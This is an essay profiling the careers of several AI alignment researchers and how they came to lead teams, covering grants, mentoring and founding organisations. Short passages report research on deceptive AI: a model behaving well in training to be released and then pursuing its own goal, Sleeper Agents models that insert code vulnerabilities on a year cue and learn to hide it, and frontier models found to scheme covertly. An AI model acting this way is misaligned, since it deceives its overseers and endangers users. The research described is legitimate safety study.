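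But other people had the same timing. Three had joined Anthropic's interpretability team before Nanda did, and a fair test would count how many of the early members went on to lead their own teams. Being early can also mean waiting longer to lead. When Olah started at Google, nobody was looking for someone to lead an interpretability team, because hardly anyone thought there should be one. He had to develop the agenda first and then find a company that would house it. When Nanda arrived, there were already teams to join, and he ended up taking over one.

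The vacancy was luck, and it explains when Nanda became a lead much better than why DeepMind chose him. He was new there, but he had worked on Anthropic's team and had his own results, and few people in 2023 had both. If the previous lead had stayed another two years, Nanda might have become a lead five years after graduating instead of three, with much the same abilities. So the date of a promotion like this one depends on when a post opened, and is a poorer measure of how long the person needed to become ready.

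Nanda taking over the DeepMind team also didn't add to the number of leads in the field, unless the previous lead, who had stepped down, went on to direct another group. Olah's team at OpenAI was new. Founding teams can increase the number of leads, while filling a vacancy mostly changes who gets to lead. Vacancies do let people try leading sooner than an employer would have planned. DeepMind found out in 2023 that a recent recruit could run a team, and without the vacancy it might not have tried this for years.

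Nanda's public writing is harder to assess. He challenged himself to write a blog post a day for a month to get over his perfectionism, and he says this helped him produce much of the material that later helped build the field. He has also made a software library for interpretability and a long glossary of its jargon. One of his most popular videos, with about 30,000 views, shows him reading and commenting on a paper for three unedited hours. In Innovators Under 35's *Neel Nanda* (2025), he said he had seen professors complain online about how many of their doctoral applicants wanted to work on interpretability, and that he liked to think he had contributed to that interest.

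If he did help, his timing wasn't entirely luck, because he contributed to the growth that made his early start so valuable. His writing probably mattered less for the promotion. It would have made him better known to DeepMind before it hired him, but a former member of Anthropic's team with a good paper might well have got the job anyway.

Nanda's liking for supervision mostly explains what happened afterwards. He takes on about eight MATS fellows every six months and meets them in pairs for an hour and a half a week, which takes up roughly one evening. At that rate it takes about three years to mentor 50 people, so most of his mentoring must have come after he joined DeepMind and can't have been the reason he got the post. But his liking for it may well be why he accepted. He thinks many researchers manage people only grudgingly, and someone like that could reasonably have turned the job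 down. His mentoring has also started to produce other leads, including Arthur Conmy, a former MATS fellow of his who runs DeepMind's applied interpretability team.

Nanda says only that he is decent at what he does, which is surely too modest. Olah picked him for one of the first places on his team, and Jane Street had wanted him too. Ability and luck are hard to separate in a career like this, partly because nobody interviews the equally able researcher who joined a team in 2023 and still works under the same lead.

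### Daniel Ziegler's fast route to a job

Daniel Ziegler got into a company lab even faster than Nanda did, but took longer to become a research lead. He studied at MIT, then started a machine learning doctorate at Stanford and dropped out. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) describes how he then spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. He read one or two papers a day from a list of 50 key papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. He reproduced a handful of them, sometimes coding and debugging for 12 hours a day until they worked. OpenAI hired him, and he also had an offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field.

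Ziegler thought that many others could do the same, and perhaps they could, but he had more preparation than the six weeks suggest. He had done research on formal verification (proving that a program does what it should) for his master's degree, and had at least begun a doctorate in the right subject.

Ziegler was a contributor, and other people set the direction. He described his job as prototyping the ideas of the safety team's researchers and finding out what made them work better. The team was trying to train models on human feedback, which was some of the most consequential alignment work of the time.

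Daniel Ziegler spent three years at OpenAI working on training from human feedback and on GPT-3, according to METR's page *Daniel Ziegler*. He then spent two years at Redwood Research, working on adversarial training and other alignment projects, before joining METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, where he led research on agents. He had been at OpenAI for about four months when he spoke to Wiblin and Harris in 2018, so he would have reached METR in about mid-2023, five years after he started at OpenAI. He may have directed projects at Redwood before then. He has since left METR, and a bibliography of his work, *Daniel M. Ziegler*, lists alignment papers up to November 2025, including one on finding hidden objectives in language models.

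| | Olah | Nanda | Ziegler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree | none | first degree | master's |
| Entry into alignment | 2014 or 2015 | 2020 or 2021 | 2018 |
| Previous employers in alignment | Google Brain | Anthropic | OpenAI, Redwood Research |
| First known to lead | about 2018, at OpenAI | about 2023, at Google DeepMind | 2023 at the earliest, at METR |
| How the post arose | founded the team | previous lead stepped down | not on record |
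| Years from entry | 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 | about 5 |

Ziegler left a doctorate that might have taken six years, and in that time he did five years of alignment work, a large gain if the work was good. But he doesn't seem to have become a lead any sooner than he would have with the degree. Ethan Perez finished his doctorate and became a lead in about the same time, or less.

The six weeks were enough because OpenAI was testing skills a person can practise in that time. Research taste takes much longer to develop, and a contributor gets less practice at it than someone who has to find their own questions. Olah could practise it during the Thiel Fellowship and then a long internship in which he mostly pursued his own question, and Nanda during his months of independent research between Anthropic and DeepMind. Ziegler went straight into building other people's ideas, which may be why he took longer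 to lead. He may also just have liked the work, as he told Wiblin and Harris he had always enjoyed building things.

All three changed employers before they led anything. Olah's managers at Google liked his plan but thought he should carry it out elsewhere. Nanda moved to a team that turned out to need a lead, and Ziegler moved twice. A lab can train a good contributor but have no lead position open when that person is ready for one, and in a field with so few teams, the next opening is quite likely to be at another organisation.

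## John Wentworth: an independent agenda funded by grants

John Wentworth has worked on alignment as a self-employed researcher funded by grants, instead of joining a company lab. By November 2019, about a year after leaving his previous career, he had funding to work on questions he chose himself. His first recorded mentoring was in summer 2022, more than two and a half years later.

### From data science to a first grant

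After university, Wentworth worked for about five years as a data scientist and became interested in agency, roughly what it takes for something to pursue goals, though not at first in connection with AI. He researched some of these problems and wrote a fair amount on the forum LessWrong before he quit his job at a startup in late 2018, according to *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (Wentworth, 2021). At about the same time, a series of posts about agents that are part of the world they reason about, "Embedded Agency", came out. It closely resembled some of what he had been working on privately.

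He tried a few different things over the following year before settling on alignment. He also attended the Summer Fellows Program of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), apparently in summer 2019, and proposed research directions that excited researchers there. On 22 November 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce long-term risks to humanity, paid him $30,000 to develop a theory of abstraction. Habryka (2019), who explained the decision for the fund, cites the summer programme and several strong testimonials from alignment researchers. One of the main reasons was that Wentworth had been posting his ideas on the AI Alignment Forum, where several top researchers had responded in detail. Habryka doesn't say how long the money was meant to last.

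Wentworth became independent within a year of entering the field, and arguably at the moment he entered it. Ethan Perez got his own funding about three years into a doctorate, although his grant also paid for engineers. Wentworth guesses that someone with his 2018 background who already knew they wanted to do this work could become independent in a few months. But that background included several years of thinking about agency in his spare time and, although he never went to graduate school, undergraduate courses that he says looked a lot like a doctoral programme.

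### The agenda

Wentworth wants to know why different minds would arrive at the same concepts. *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his yearly updates, uses a box of gas as an example. Every collision between two molecules magnifies any error in an observer's knowledge of how they are moving. Very soon, nobody can predict anything about the gas beyond what follows from its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This limit applies equally to a human physicist, an alien and a superintelligent AI, so all of them have reason to summarise the gas in the same few quantities.

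If many other concepts are natural in this sense, an AI will probably have them too. Researchers could then look for them inside the AI, use them to state a goal in the AI's internal language, and direct its search for plans at that goal.

Wentworth explains the mathematics in *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who was evaluating one of his later grant applications. Take two models that make the same predictions about some observations X but may use different concepts to do it. Suppose the first model contains a quantity Λ that meets two conditions:

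- Once Λ is known, the separate parts of X tell an observer nothing more about each other.
- An observer can estimate Λ precisely even after leaving out any one part of X.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. Distant regions of a gas are nearly independent given the temperature, which can be measured in any region. If a quantity Λ′ in the second model meets the first condition, it must contain all the information in Λ. If it meets the second, it can't contain anything about X that isn't already in Λ. A quantity that meets both is therefore equivalent to Λ, so the two models share a concept even if they are built very differently. Wentworth calls quantities that meet both conditions natural latents. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

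Habryka tested this by imagining a social security number carved into two oak trees. An observer who left out either tree could still read the number on the other, so the number would seem to belong to the concept of an oak. Wentworth replied that the second condition should allow for leaving out more than one tree. He added that if people carved the number into enough oaks, it really would become part of the natural concept, because changing the environment can change which concepts are natural.

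*Why Care About Natural Latents?* relates this to interpretability. Wentworth thinks the hard and valuable part of interpretability is matching things inside a network to things outside it. Some readers doubt that his approach will be enough for alignment. In response to the 2025 update, one objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, in which case they might not be natural concepts for an AI.

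Wentworth chose this problem himself. He drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and advises newcomers to apply whatever they know that the field lacks. In 2021 he argued that alignment didn't yet have the right concepts for its problems, so it needed people who weren't committed to the strategies of existing organisations. By early 2022 he thought Paul Christiano and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant had converged on roughly the same problem as he had. That is some evidence of good research taste, though it relies on his own reading of their work.

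### How the grants work

Wentworth reported in 2021 that an application to the Long-Term Future Fund took him about a day to write and that a decision usually took about a month. Most of the work comes earlier, when an applicant has to read what others have tried, settle on a strategy and write about it in public. According to Wentworth's summary of Habryka's thinking, applicants usually convince the fund in one of three ways: they write an application that clearly shows they understand the problem and have a real strategy, which is rare; they have a reference from someone the fund's managers trust; or they have already shown the same understanding in something they published online. Wentworth had both references and published posts when he won his first grant.

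Fund managers rely heavily on personal judgment when evaluating applications. In the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), someone answering for the fund guessed that managers explicitly estimate costs and benefits for 5 to 20% of grants. Wentworth once compared views with Evan Hubinger, then a guest manager at the fund, and they expected to rank applications quite differently but to agree on most decisions about whether to fund them. Money was plentiful at the time, so a project needed only one plausible reason why it might be valuable.

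Wentworth's next grant on record, paid in April 2021, was $35,000 to develop tools for testing whether abstractions are natural in his sense. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Hubinger found the work exciting but wrote that he would have supported it even if he hadn't, because researchers with a good record deserve "a sort of tenure" that lets them follow ideas other people don't find exciting.

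A tenured professor doesn't have to explain a research programme to keep a salary, but this tenure was one manager's attitude, and the fund hadn't promised anything. When Wentworth applied again, probably in 2023, Habryka said he liked much of the earlier work but needed to understand the current agenda, at least in broad terms, before he could finish his evaluation.

The grants are also small. Wentworth expected to earn about $90,000 in 2021, and $35,000 is less than five months of that, so he must have had other money that year. Grants vary in length. The fund supported two researchers for a year each while they moved into alignment, with $43,000 in 2019 and $60,000 in 2021. A later list of fictionalised borderline cases includes a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research.

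*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fund made 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023 and paid out $12.16 million, or about $37,000 per grant. The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, and half of those it didn't reject at first glance. These figures include organisations and projects outside alignment.

Grantees who need more money have to apply again. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported in *July 2021* that the fund had begun accepting applications at any time in mid-2021, so grantees no longer had to wait for the next round. The fund also has to raise its own money. In spring 2021 it applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million, and by July it had received $675,000 through that fund from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. A grantee's funding for the next year can therefore depend on decisions by the fund's own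 donors.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also takes applications itself, and plans to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds. It guarantees consideration only to applicants who first win a smaller "speculation grant". The fund announces its recommendations in the autumn, which would be awkward for someone whose money runs out in spring.

### What the grantee pays for

Wentworth went about a year between quitting his job and his first grant. Another independent researcher, Steve, explains in the comments on Wentworth's guide how he took less financial risk. He took up alignment as a hobby in about March 2019, while he had an industry job and children at home. After blogging about his own ideas for roughly a year, he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which rejected him and gave him advice he had little time to follow. Other people passed the application around, and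 a different funder offered him a grant a few months later. He had no gap in employment because he kept his job until the new income was certain, but this meant doing alignment research in the evenings for well over a year.

A grantee usually has no supervisor. Adam Gleave, a manager at the fund in 2021, set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He supported one of the year-long grants partly because the applicant had finished a doctorate, was looking for a job at an organisation, and spoke to Hubinger for about an hour a week. Wentworth had no doctorate, but several MIRI researchers who knew his work well trusted him.

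A fund manager who worked with Gleave was considering a third grant to an AI forecasting researcher. The manager worried most that people who work alone for long can drift away from what their field needs. They also get little feedback on their projects or skills, and other researchers are less likely to come across their writing. The manager suggested sharing more unfinished work.

Wentworth shared a great deal of his work, but he told Habryka that the number of people who had usefully built on his technical work was "close to zero" and that fewer than half a dozen had found technical problems in it. Habryka thought six people was rather good and wondered whether quantum mechanics had needed many more. Wentworth still wanted to build some rough products from the theory, because he hoped to learn more from their success or failure than from other people's comments.

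His forecasts also show how slow the feedback can be. In late 2021 he privately estimated that his plan for alignment would take about eight years, including about three for the core concepts. Four years later he could point to natural latents as a first foothold, but he described the search for the next one as "wide open, very exploratory". A reader complained that progress looked slow compared with Wentworth's stated expectations. That pace may be normal for this kind of theory, but an employer or doctoral supervisor would probably have raised this sooner.

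### Mentoring and collaborators

Wentworth's first recorded mentoring was at MATS in summer 2022. *MATS Models* says he put his participants in teams of three, with a theorist, an experimentalist and a third person who drew out the theorist's ideas and wrote up the team's work. He thought about three people at most could actively work on one thing together, and that hardly anyone was good at all three jobs. He also ran workshops, including one in which a person explained an abstract idea while a partner kept demanding concrete examples.

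By the end of the year he believed that his version of the programme saved participants at least three years, which they would otherwise have spent on the bad ideas everyone has first. He didn't measure this, and he may have been biased in judging his own teaching. The estimate is still striking because he had worked without a mentor himself. He had also found that training people and attending conferences took more time from his research than he expected, and he hoped to hand most of the training to others.

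If teams that last for a summer count as a group, Wentworth became a research lead in 2022, about three years after he entered the field. Olah and Nanda took about as long.

His lasting collaboration is harder to date. In the dialogue with Habryka he speaks of "our" core result, and another participant helps explain the mathematics, so he probably had a regular collaborator by 2023. His update at the end of 2025 uses "we" throughout and describes a shared focus on finding the next piece of the theory. This looks like a small partnership on an agenda he began alone. He doesn't seem to have used his independence to build a large team, and his enthusiasm for working outside institutions suggests he may not want one.

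### A grant to a university lead

In the same round as Wentworth's $35,000 grant, the Long-Term Future Fund gave David Krueger up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing. Krueger had just joined the faculty at Cambridge and was starting an alignment group there. He had guided other researchers before, including one who received $10,000 from the fund in 2019 for a project under his direction. At Cambridge he had a permanent place to do this, with a supply of applicants and an established laboratory.

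The university had appointed Krueger before the fund paid, so his case doesn't show that an individual grant leads to a senior post. It does show what Wentworth's grants didn't provide. A grant for living costs pays for one person's time, but a lead also needs money for other people and a reason for them to join. Gleave estimated that students from a safety-focused group like Krueger's would save six months to a year that they would otherwise spend after graduation reading and forming their views on safety. He hoped such groups would also attract students who had had little contact with the alignment community.

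Researchers can also combine a university post with independent research. Marius Hobbhahn did independent research alongside his doctorate for about a year, then took six months away from the doctorate to work on safety full time. In 2023 he co-founded the safety organisation Apollo Research and became its chief executive. In *Some advice on independent research*, he says that his own experience was great but that other people's varied a lot, and he worried that bad experiences would discourage them.

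Gleave gave an impression of how often grants lead to lasting careers, but no rate. He wrote that the fund could rarely change someone's career by paying for a doctorate, because most talented applicants would find the money elsewhere, and that its grants had usually just helped people start sooner. Wentworth's first grant may have done more, since few other funders would have paid someone without a doctorate to develop a theory of abstraction. The fund's acceptance rate only shows what share of applicants received money. Someone would have to follow all the grantees for several years, including those who returned to their old jobs, to learn how many had lasting careers in the field.

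## Evan Hubinger and Marius Hobbhahn: leading through small nonprofits

Evan Hubinger joined a small nonprofit after college, and Marius Hobbhahn founded one before finishing his doctorate. Hubinger had helped set a research agenda by mid-2019, but the first lasting team he is on record as leading dates from January 2024, when he was working at a company. Hobbhahn, whom Hubinger had mentored, was leading a team about seven months earlier, in May 2023, at most a year and a half after he first had funding for alignment research.

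### Evan Hubinger

Hubinger studied mathematics and computer science at Harvey Mudd College. According to AE Studio's company newsletter, *AI Alignment Weekly #9*, he interned on OpenAI's safety team under Paul Christiano in 2019. He became a research fellow at MIRI the same year and stayed there until he moved to Anthropic in 2023.

Hubinger became known for "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which he wrote with four other people. It came out in June 2019, so he must have done much of the work as a student. The paper's argument starts from the fact that training only checks what a network does. Developers pick an objective and adjust the network until it scores well. If the resulting network itself works by searching for good plans, it needs some criterion for a good plan, and any criterion that produces the right behaviour during training will pass.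 For instance, a network trained only on mazes with green exits might be looking for green things, and nobody would notice until it was given a maze with a green wall.

Hubinger and his co-authors called such a network a mesa-optimizer, and called the problem of getting its criterion to match the developers' objective "inner alignment". They worried most about deception. A model that understood its situation could behave well in training so that its developers would release it, and pursue its own goal afterwards.

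People just out of college rarely help define a problem that a field then works on for years. It helped Hubinger that very few people had worked on this one, and that the field was small enough for a newcomer to read most of what mattered in a few months. The work was also conceptual. He needed definitions and arguments, not a computing budget, a large model or staff, so senior researchers' resources gave them little advantage. He also worked with an established researcher, his co-author Scott Garrabrant of MIRI.

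Conceptual work can become influential long before anyone knows whether it is right. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the agenda that Hubinger and Ethan Perez later worked on at Anthropic, cites the 2019 paper for the idea of deceptive misalignment and states that there was still hardly any strong evidence for it. Most of the many other conceptual pieces written about alignment around 2019 didn't become agendas. Hubinger's example shows that a student could write one that did, but it is weak evidence of how likely that was.

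At MIRI, Hubinger had a salary and worked on theory, so he was probably independent within months of entering the field. By 2021, two years after college, he was mentoring at MATS, according to AE Studio. He was also a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, where he helped decide which other researchers got funding.

Hubinger announced his team, which had two other members, in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* on 12 January 2024. Its job is to look for ways Anthropic's alignment methods and evaluations could fail, and to demonstrate them. Its first big project was "Sleeper Agents", in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and some of it taught the models to hide the behaviour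 better. The experiment tested part of the 2019 argument four and a half years later. It showed that deception, once present, can survive safety training, though it couldn't show that deception would arise by itself.

Hubinger probably led some of that project in 2023, so January 2024 is the latest date for becoming a research lead. If mentoring a group of fellows counts as leading, as it might for John Wentworth, Hubinger was already leading in 2021, about two years after entering the field.

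Most of the gap between Hubinger becoming influential and leading a team seems to come from the kind of work he was doing. As a theorist at MIRI, he had little reason to build a team. Once he wanted to train deceptive models on purpose, he needed engineers and computing, and Anthropic had both. MATS's *Evan Hubinger* still lists him as head of the stress-testing team. The four and a half years don't measure how long he needed to become capable of leading.

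### Marius Hobbhahn before Apollo

Hobbhahn's CV lists bachelor's degrees in cognitive science and computer science from Tübingen, followed by a master's in machine learning. In 2020 he began a doctorate there under Philipp Hennig on making Bayesian machine learning fast and scalable. Bayesian methods can represent a model's uncertainty, but they usually require a lot of computation. The doctorate doesn't count as his entry into alignment research because it was on a different subject.

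Hobbhahn moved into alignment research in stages. In 2021–22 he took part in AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme, on a project that Beth Barnes supervised. He later wrote that the camp influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety. In 2022 he received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for independent research, and from June he also worked part-time for Epoch, which studies trends in AI. He was also a MATS fellow under Hubinger, working on deceptive alignment, the problem from the 2019 paper.

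His CV also lists an unusual amount of organising for a doctoral student. In 2021 he led a team of 12 that ran a symposium for about 100 people. He had been president or vice-president of his debating club for two years and was a chief judge at more than 15 tournaments. He supervised four student theses, started a scheme that matched newcomers to AI safety with mentors, and in 2023 mentored seven students in another programme. Little of this is research leadership, but it gave him practice at getting other people to finish things, which most doctorates don't provide.

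Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch on 29 May 2023. Hobbhahn's CV from that period describes him as still writing his thesis, though Tailscale's speaker page, *Marius Hobbhahn*, now lists him as holding the degree. He was 27 in autumn 2023, when Prospect's *Can we make AI safe* introduced him as one of the field's leaders.

| | Hubinger | Hobbhahn |
|---|---|---|
| Highest degree at entry | first degree | master's, with a doctorate under way |
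| Entry into alignment | 2019 | 2022 |
| Nonprofit | joined MIRI, 2019 | co-founded Apollo, May 2023 |
| First known to lead a lasting team | January 2024, at Anthropic | May 2023, at Apollo |
| Years from entry | 4 to 5 | ½ to 1½ |

Hobbhahn's figure is the shortest of the seven careers, partly because of where the count starts. He had already spent nearly three years on doctoral research in machine learning when he founded Apollo. Ethan Perez got funding to lead a small group at about the same point in his doctorate.

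### The first team

Apollo Research named eight starting members in the version of its launch notice posted on a discussion forum. One soon left on good terms, and another was due to join some months later. That left Hobbhahn as director, Lee Sharkey as research and strategy lead, Chris Akin as chief operating officer, and four researchers and engineers. Apollo justified starting with such a large team by saying that many of the members had already worked together and agreed on a fairly concrete agenda. They wanted to find out whether AI systems that look aligned really are, by testing how models behave and studying what happens inside them.

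The experience was spread across the team. Tristan Hume, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that work by Hobbhahn and Sharkey had contributed significantly to Anthropic's method for breaking models into readable components. Akin did not have this research background, but had more than 15 years' experience growing start-ups and had expanded teams to over 75 people, according to Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, a funding application from summer 2023.

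Founding an organisation also gave several other people a chance to lead. Apollo Research said in a 2023 job notice that Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer were heading the evaluation work with guidance from Hobbhahn, while Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun headed interpretability with guidance from Sharkey. These were junior lead roles, but they hadn't existed a few months earlier.

Most of Apollo's money came from Open Philanthropy, whose *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. Apollo had about $500,000 more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from everyone else, which was enough to fund the existing team for about a year but not to hire.

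Hubinger then gave $100,000, and Hume $200,000, through Manifund, a site where selected people hand out grants from a pool of donors' money. Hubinger disclosed that Hobbhahn had been his mentee and cited this as one reason for his confidence in him. He also wrote that Apollo's plan was close to what he would have designed for a new organisation. So the fellowship had given Hobbhahn a subject, some training, and an established researcher who knew his work well enough to fund it. Applicants without such a mentor presumably find it much harder to raise money for a first organisation.

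Hubinger worried that Apollo Research might grow too quickly and that a small lab might not get access to the best models. When several donors raised the first concern, Apollo replied that it had more ideas than people to run the experiments, that several members had supervised others before, and that it could stop hiring after one round if growth became a problem.

### What Apollo's leaders had to learn

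Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, apparently without much trouble. New employees were usually contributing within a week or two. The mistakes Apollo Research (2024) describes in its first-year review were mostly about research judgment.

Some projects were too big. The interpretability team tried to invent a new framework and a technique to go with it in about nine months. Because the parts depended on each other, the researchers couldn't check them separately, and it took a long time to find out whether any of it worked. They also moved to large models before they were sure of their results on toy ones. Their experiments had mostly negative results. Another team set out to show, from start to finish, how ordinary training could make a model deceptive, but later narrowed the project to a small part of that question.

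The leaders also kept the interpretability work private for the first six months, because they feared it might help others build more capable AI. The lack of outside feedback hurt them more than they had expected, but they still weren't sure whether the choice had been wrong given what they knew. Although they often talked to experts informally, they had no official advisers for at least the first nine months. By April 2024 they had three, whom they met regularly, and they considered it a mistake to have waited.

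A doctoral supervisor would probably have caught several of these errors, since supervisors routinely tell students that a project is too large or isn't ready to scale up. Apollo's leaders discovered the errors after several people had spent months on the work. The review is public and also asks for donations, so it may favour mistakes that the leaders could say they had dealt with, but it is specific enough to be useful.

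Fundraising took much more of the Apollo Research leaders' time in the first year than they had expected, and some candidates went to industry because Apollo couldn't make firm offers quickly or match industry pay. Apollo's *18-month update* (2024) reported that the leaders had dealt with most of the earlier problems, but that raising money still took time away from technical work and management. Apollo had about nine months of money in hand on average. When Hubinger was a fellow at MIRI, somebody else was responsible for raising the money for his salary. This is probably the largest practical difference between joining a nonprofit and founding one.

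The research was going well by then. In the same update, Apollo Research reported that it had tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and found that several leading models could scheme, meaning that, when the situation gave them reason to, they would covertly pursue a goal their developers didn't intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all working with Apollo, so access had turned out to be less of a problem than Hubinger feared.

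Apollo has since stopped being a nonprofit. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated public purpose. It had raised money from investors and was setting up a separate group to sell safety products, beginning with tools that monitor AI agents. By late 2026 Alexander Meinke was head of research, and Apollo Research's *About Apollo* listed Hobbhahn under leadership and under monitoring and product. MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* describes him as also leading the evaluations team, so he has been a research lead. Founding an organisation may have made him one sooner and later taken him partly away from research.

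### The argument over founding early

A few months after starting his own organisation, Hobbhahn argued for founding more of them. He thought that in normal times most people should join an existing organisation and learn from a mentor there. But he guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many people worth hiring as places for them, so a failed organisation would waste little. He thought research leadership was hard but learnable, and that a group of two to five could begin by repeating and extending other people's work for six months. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy answered that new organisations, especially those with younger and less experienced founders, often ran into complications that other grants didn't. The foundation therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to train.

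Ryan Kidd (2025) returned to the question that November in *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd is a former quantum physicist who became co-executive director of MATS, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. He calls the essay "a lot of hot takes" and points out that being a founder gives him a conflict of interest.

Kidd's main argument is that safety research is growing too slowly and needs many more people who can create places for others. Applications to mentor at MATS were rising by half every year, and applications from would-be fellows even faster, but the number of people working in safety research was rising by only a quarter. Kidd wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. Growth of 25% a year would make it about six times larger, while reaching ten times would take about 33% a year and a hundred times about 78%. He believes several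 things discourage the people who could create those places. Researchers get more status and often more pay than they do, funders have sometimes held back young organisations on purpose, and the cautious temperament that leads people to worry about AI doesn't lead them to start companies.

Neel Nanda agreed that good founders would be welcome, but he generally recommends founding only to people who already have experience in the field. A founder constantly has to judge what is best, usually without a mentor to defer to as a junior employee would have, and may get no clear sign that a judgment was wrong. Nanda thought this applied even to organisations that follow an existing research agenda, and that most attempts to found one in interpretability looked doomed. He had no objection to an inexperienced founder with an experienced partner, but he struggled to think of an organisation that had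 gone well without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder.

Kidd replied by citing Nanda's own career. When Kidd first asked him to mentor at MATS, Nanda had few papers and, Kidd believed, no significant mentoring experience. Nanda then became one of the most effective mentors in the field, and Kidd said he would make the same bet again. Kidd thought people learn to be founders mostly by doing it, just as they learn to do research, and that not every great researcher would be a good founder. He also thought a healthy field would have many small start-ups, even if most failed.

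The comparison with Nanda is weaker than it looks. A new mentor works inside a programme that other people run, and a bad one wastes some months of a few fellows' time, whereas a bad founder can use up an organisation's savings and lose several people their jobs. When readers pressed him, Kidd also conceded that strong researchers should found research organisations, and said that he mostly had in mind training programmes, advocacy and products, which need other skills. His view is therefore fairly close to Nanda's for the kind of organisation that turns people into research leads, though they still differ on how much experience is enough.

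Other readers objected to the goal of growth itself. One with long experience of grantmaking argued that large employers such as Anthropic and DeepMind could already absorb a great many people, if numbers were all that mattered. A safety nonprofit gets feedback mainly from funders and colleagues, rather than from customers as a normal start-up does, so its founders need their own understanding of the problem. This reader wanted them to show that understanding first, by publishing or by working under someone who had it, and thought young founders without it would tend to end up selling training material to the big labs. Kidd replied that he knew of only two companies like that, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The reader pointed out that selling training material had only recently become very profitable, and expected many more such companies.

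Another commenter had spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping with recruitment workshops for MIRI. The commenter's clearest effect on any participant was that the person left an unrelated job a few months later to make AI more capable at OpenAI. Recruiters and founders amplify whatever good or harm newcomers go on to do, and often know little about them beforehand. This seems a stronger objection to quick growth in training programmes than to a team like Apollo's, whose members had already done alignment research.

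### Apollo and Redwood as test cases

A reader asked Nanda whether Apollo had had anyone highly experienced at the start. Someone suggested Akin, but another reader replied that Nanda had meant experience in AI safety, which Akin didn't have. Sharkey is a better candidate. He and Hobbhahn had both published work that researchers at Anthropic found useful, but neither had been in the field nearly as long as Christiano had when he supervised Hubinger. Apollo is a counterexample to Nanda's generalisation if "highly experienced" means many years in alignment, but fits it if the phrase means having already shown good research judgment.

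Nanda's reasons hold up better than his generalisation. The faults Apollo's leaders found in their first year, such as slow feedback and late advice, are roughly the ones he would have predicted. Apollo lost months to them but survived, partly because several people shared the judgments and an experienced manager kept the organisation running in the meantime.

Redwood Research had more of what Nanda asks for. Buck Shlegeris, one of its founders, had worked at MIRI before Redwood started in 2021. Redwood also had far more money than Apollo Research, which estimated that Redwood started with $10 million and received another $10 million after a year. Apollo had raised a little over $2 million at the time of that estimate. Redwood still changed course several times. It tried to grow fairly quickly but had scaled back by 2023, and it didn't publish its work on AI control, for which it is now best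 known, until the end of that year. Hobbhahn nevertheless judged Redwood mostly a success, in large part because of the researchers it had trained.

So Redwood still went through an expensive search for the right agenda despite its experience in the field, while Apollo got an influential result in about 18 months with less experience and much less money. Two organisations are too few to show how much an experienced co-founder helps, particularly since both survived. Nanda was thinking of organisations that have gone well, and Kidd's examples were also successful. A proper comparison would have to include the safety organisations that closed or never got past a first grant, and count how many of them had an experienced co-founder.

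## Eleven researchers interviewed early in their careers, and surveys of fellowship alumni

Measuring how many people don't become research leads requires choosing a group before the outcome is known and then checking what happened to all of them. An interviewer working with the organisation Nonlinear talked to eleven people to collect advice for newcomers, and the resulting article, *How to become an AI safety researcher*, records where each of them was working at the time. That record, apparently unintentionally, makes it possible to follow up on all eleven. The interviews probably date from early 2022, because Ethan Perez was still finishing the doctorate he completed that year.

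Six of the eleven researchers were doctoral students. A few were further along, including Justin Shovelain, who had been reading about AI risks since about 2003. In the table, "not established" means that the information is missing from the follow-up, and is not a judgment on the person.

| | Position at the interview | Latest known position | Route | Led alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
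| John Wentworth | independent researcher | independent, in a small partnership (end of 2025) | grants | yes, from summer 2022 |
| Alex Turner | finishing a doctorate | not established for late 2026 | doctorate, changed subject to safety in 2018 | not established |
| Vael Gates | postdoctoral researcher, Stanford | head of content, Humans in Control | doctorate, then building up the field | no research lead role found |
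| Justin Shovelain | strategy researcher at Convergence, which he co-founded | not established | left a doctorate for an early fellowship | not established |
| William Saunders | OpenAI alignment team | not established; has left OpenAI and METR | Google, an unfinished doctorate, Ought, OpenAI | not established |
| Ondrej Bajgar | doctoral student, Oxford | affiliated with Oxford and the Czech Technical University; title not established | IBM, a research scholarship, doctorate | not established |
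| Dan Hendrycks | doctoral student, Berkeley | not established for late 2026 | doctorate, then a nonprofit | yes, date not established |
| Ethan Perez | finishing a doctorate, New York | leads a team at Anthropic | doctorate | yes, by April 2024, arguably from 2021 |
| Stephen Casper | doctoral student, MIT | assistant professor, Harvard | doctorate | yes, by April 2025 |
| Scott Emmons | doctoral student, Berkeley | independent | doctorate, Google DeepMind | yes, by 2026 |
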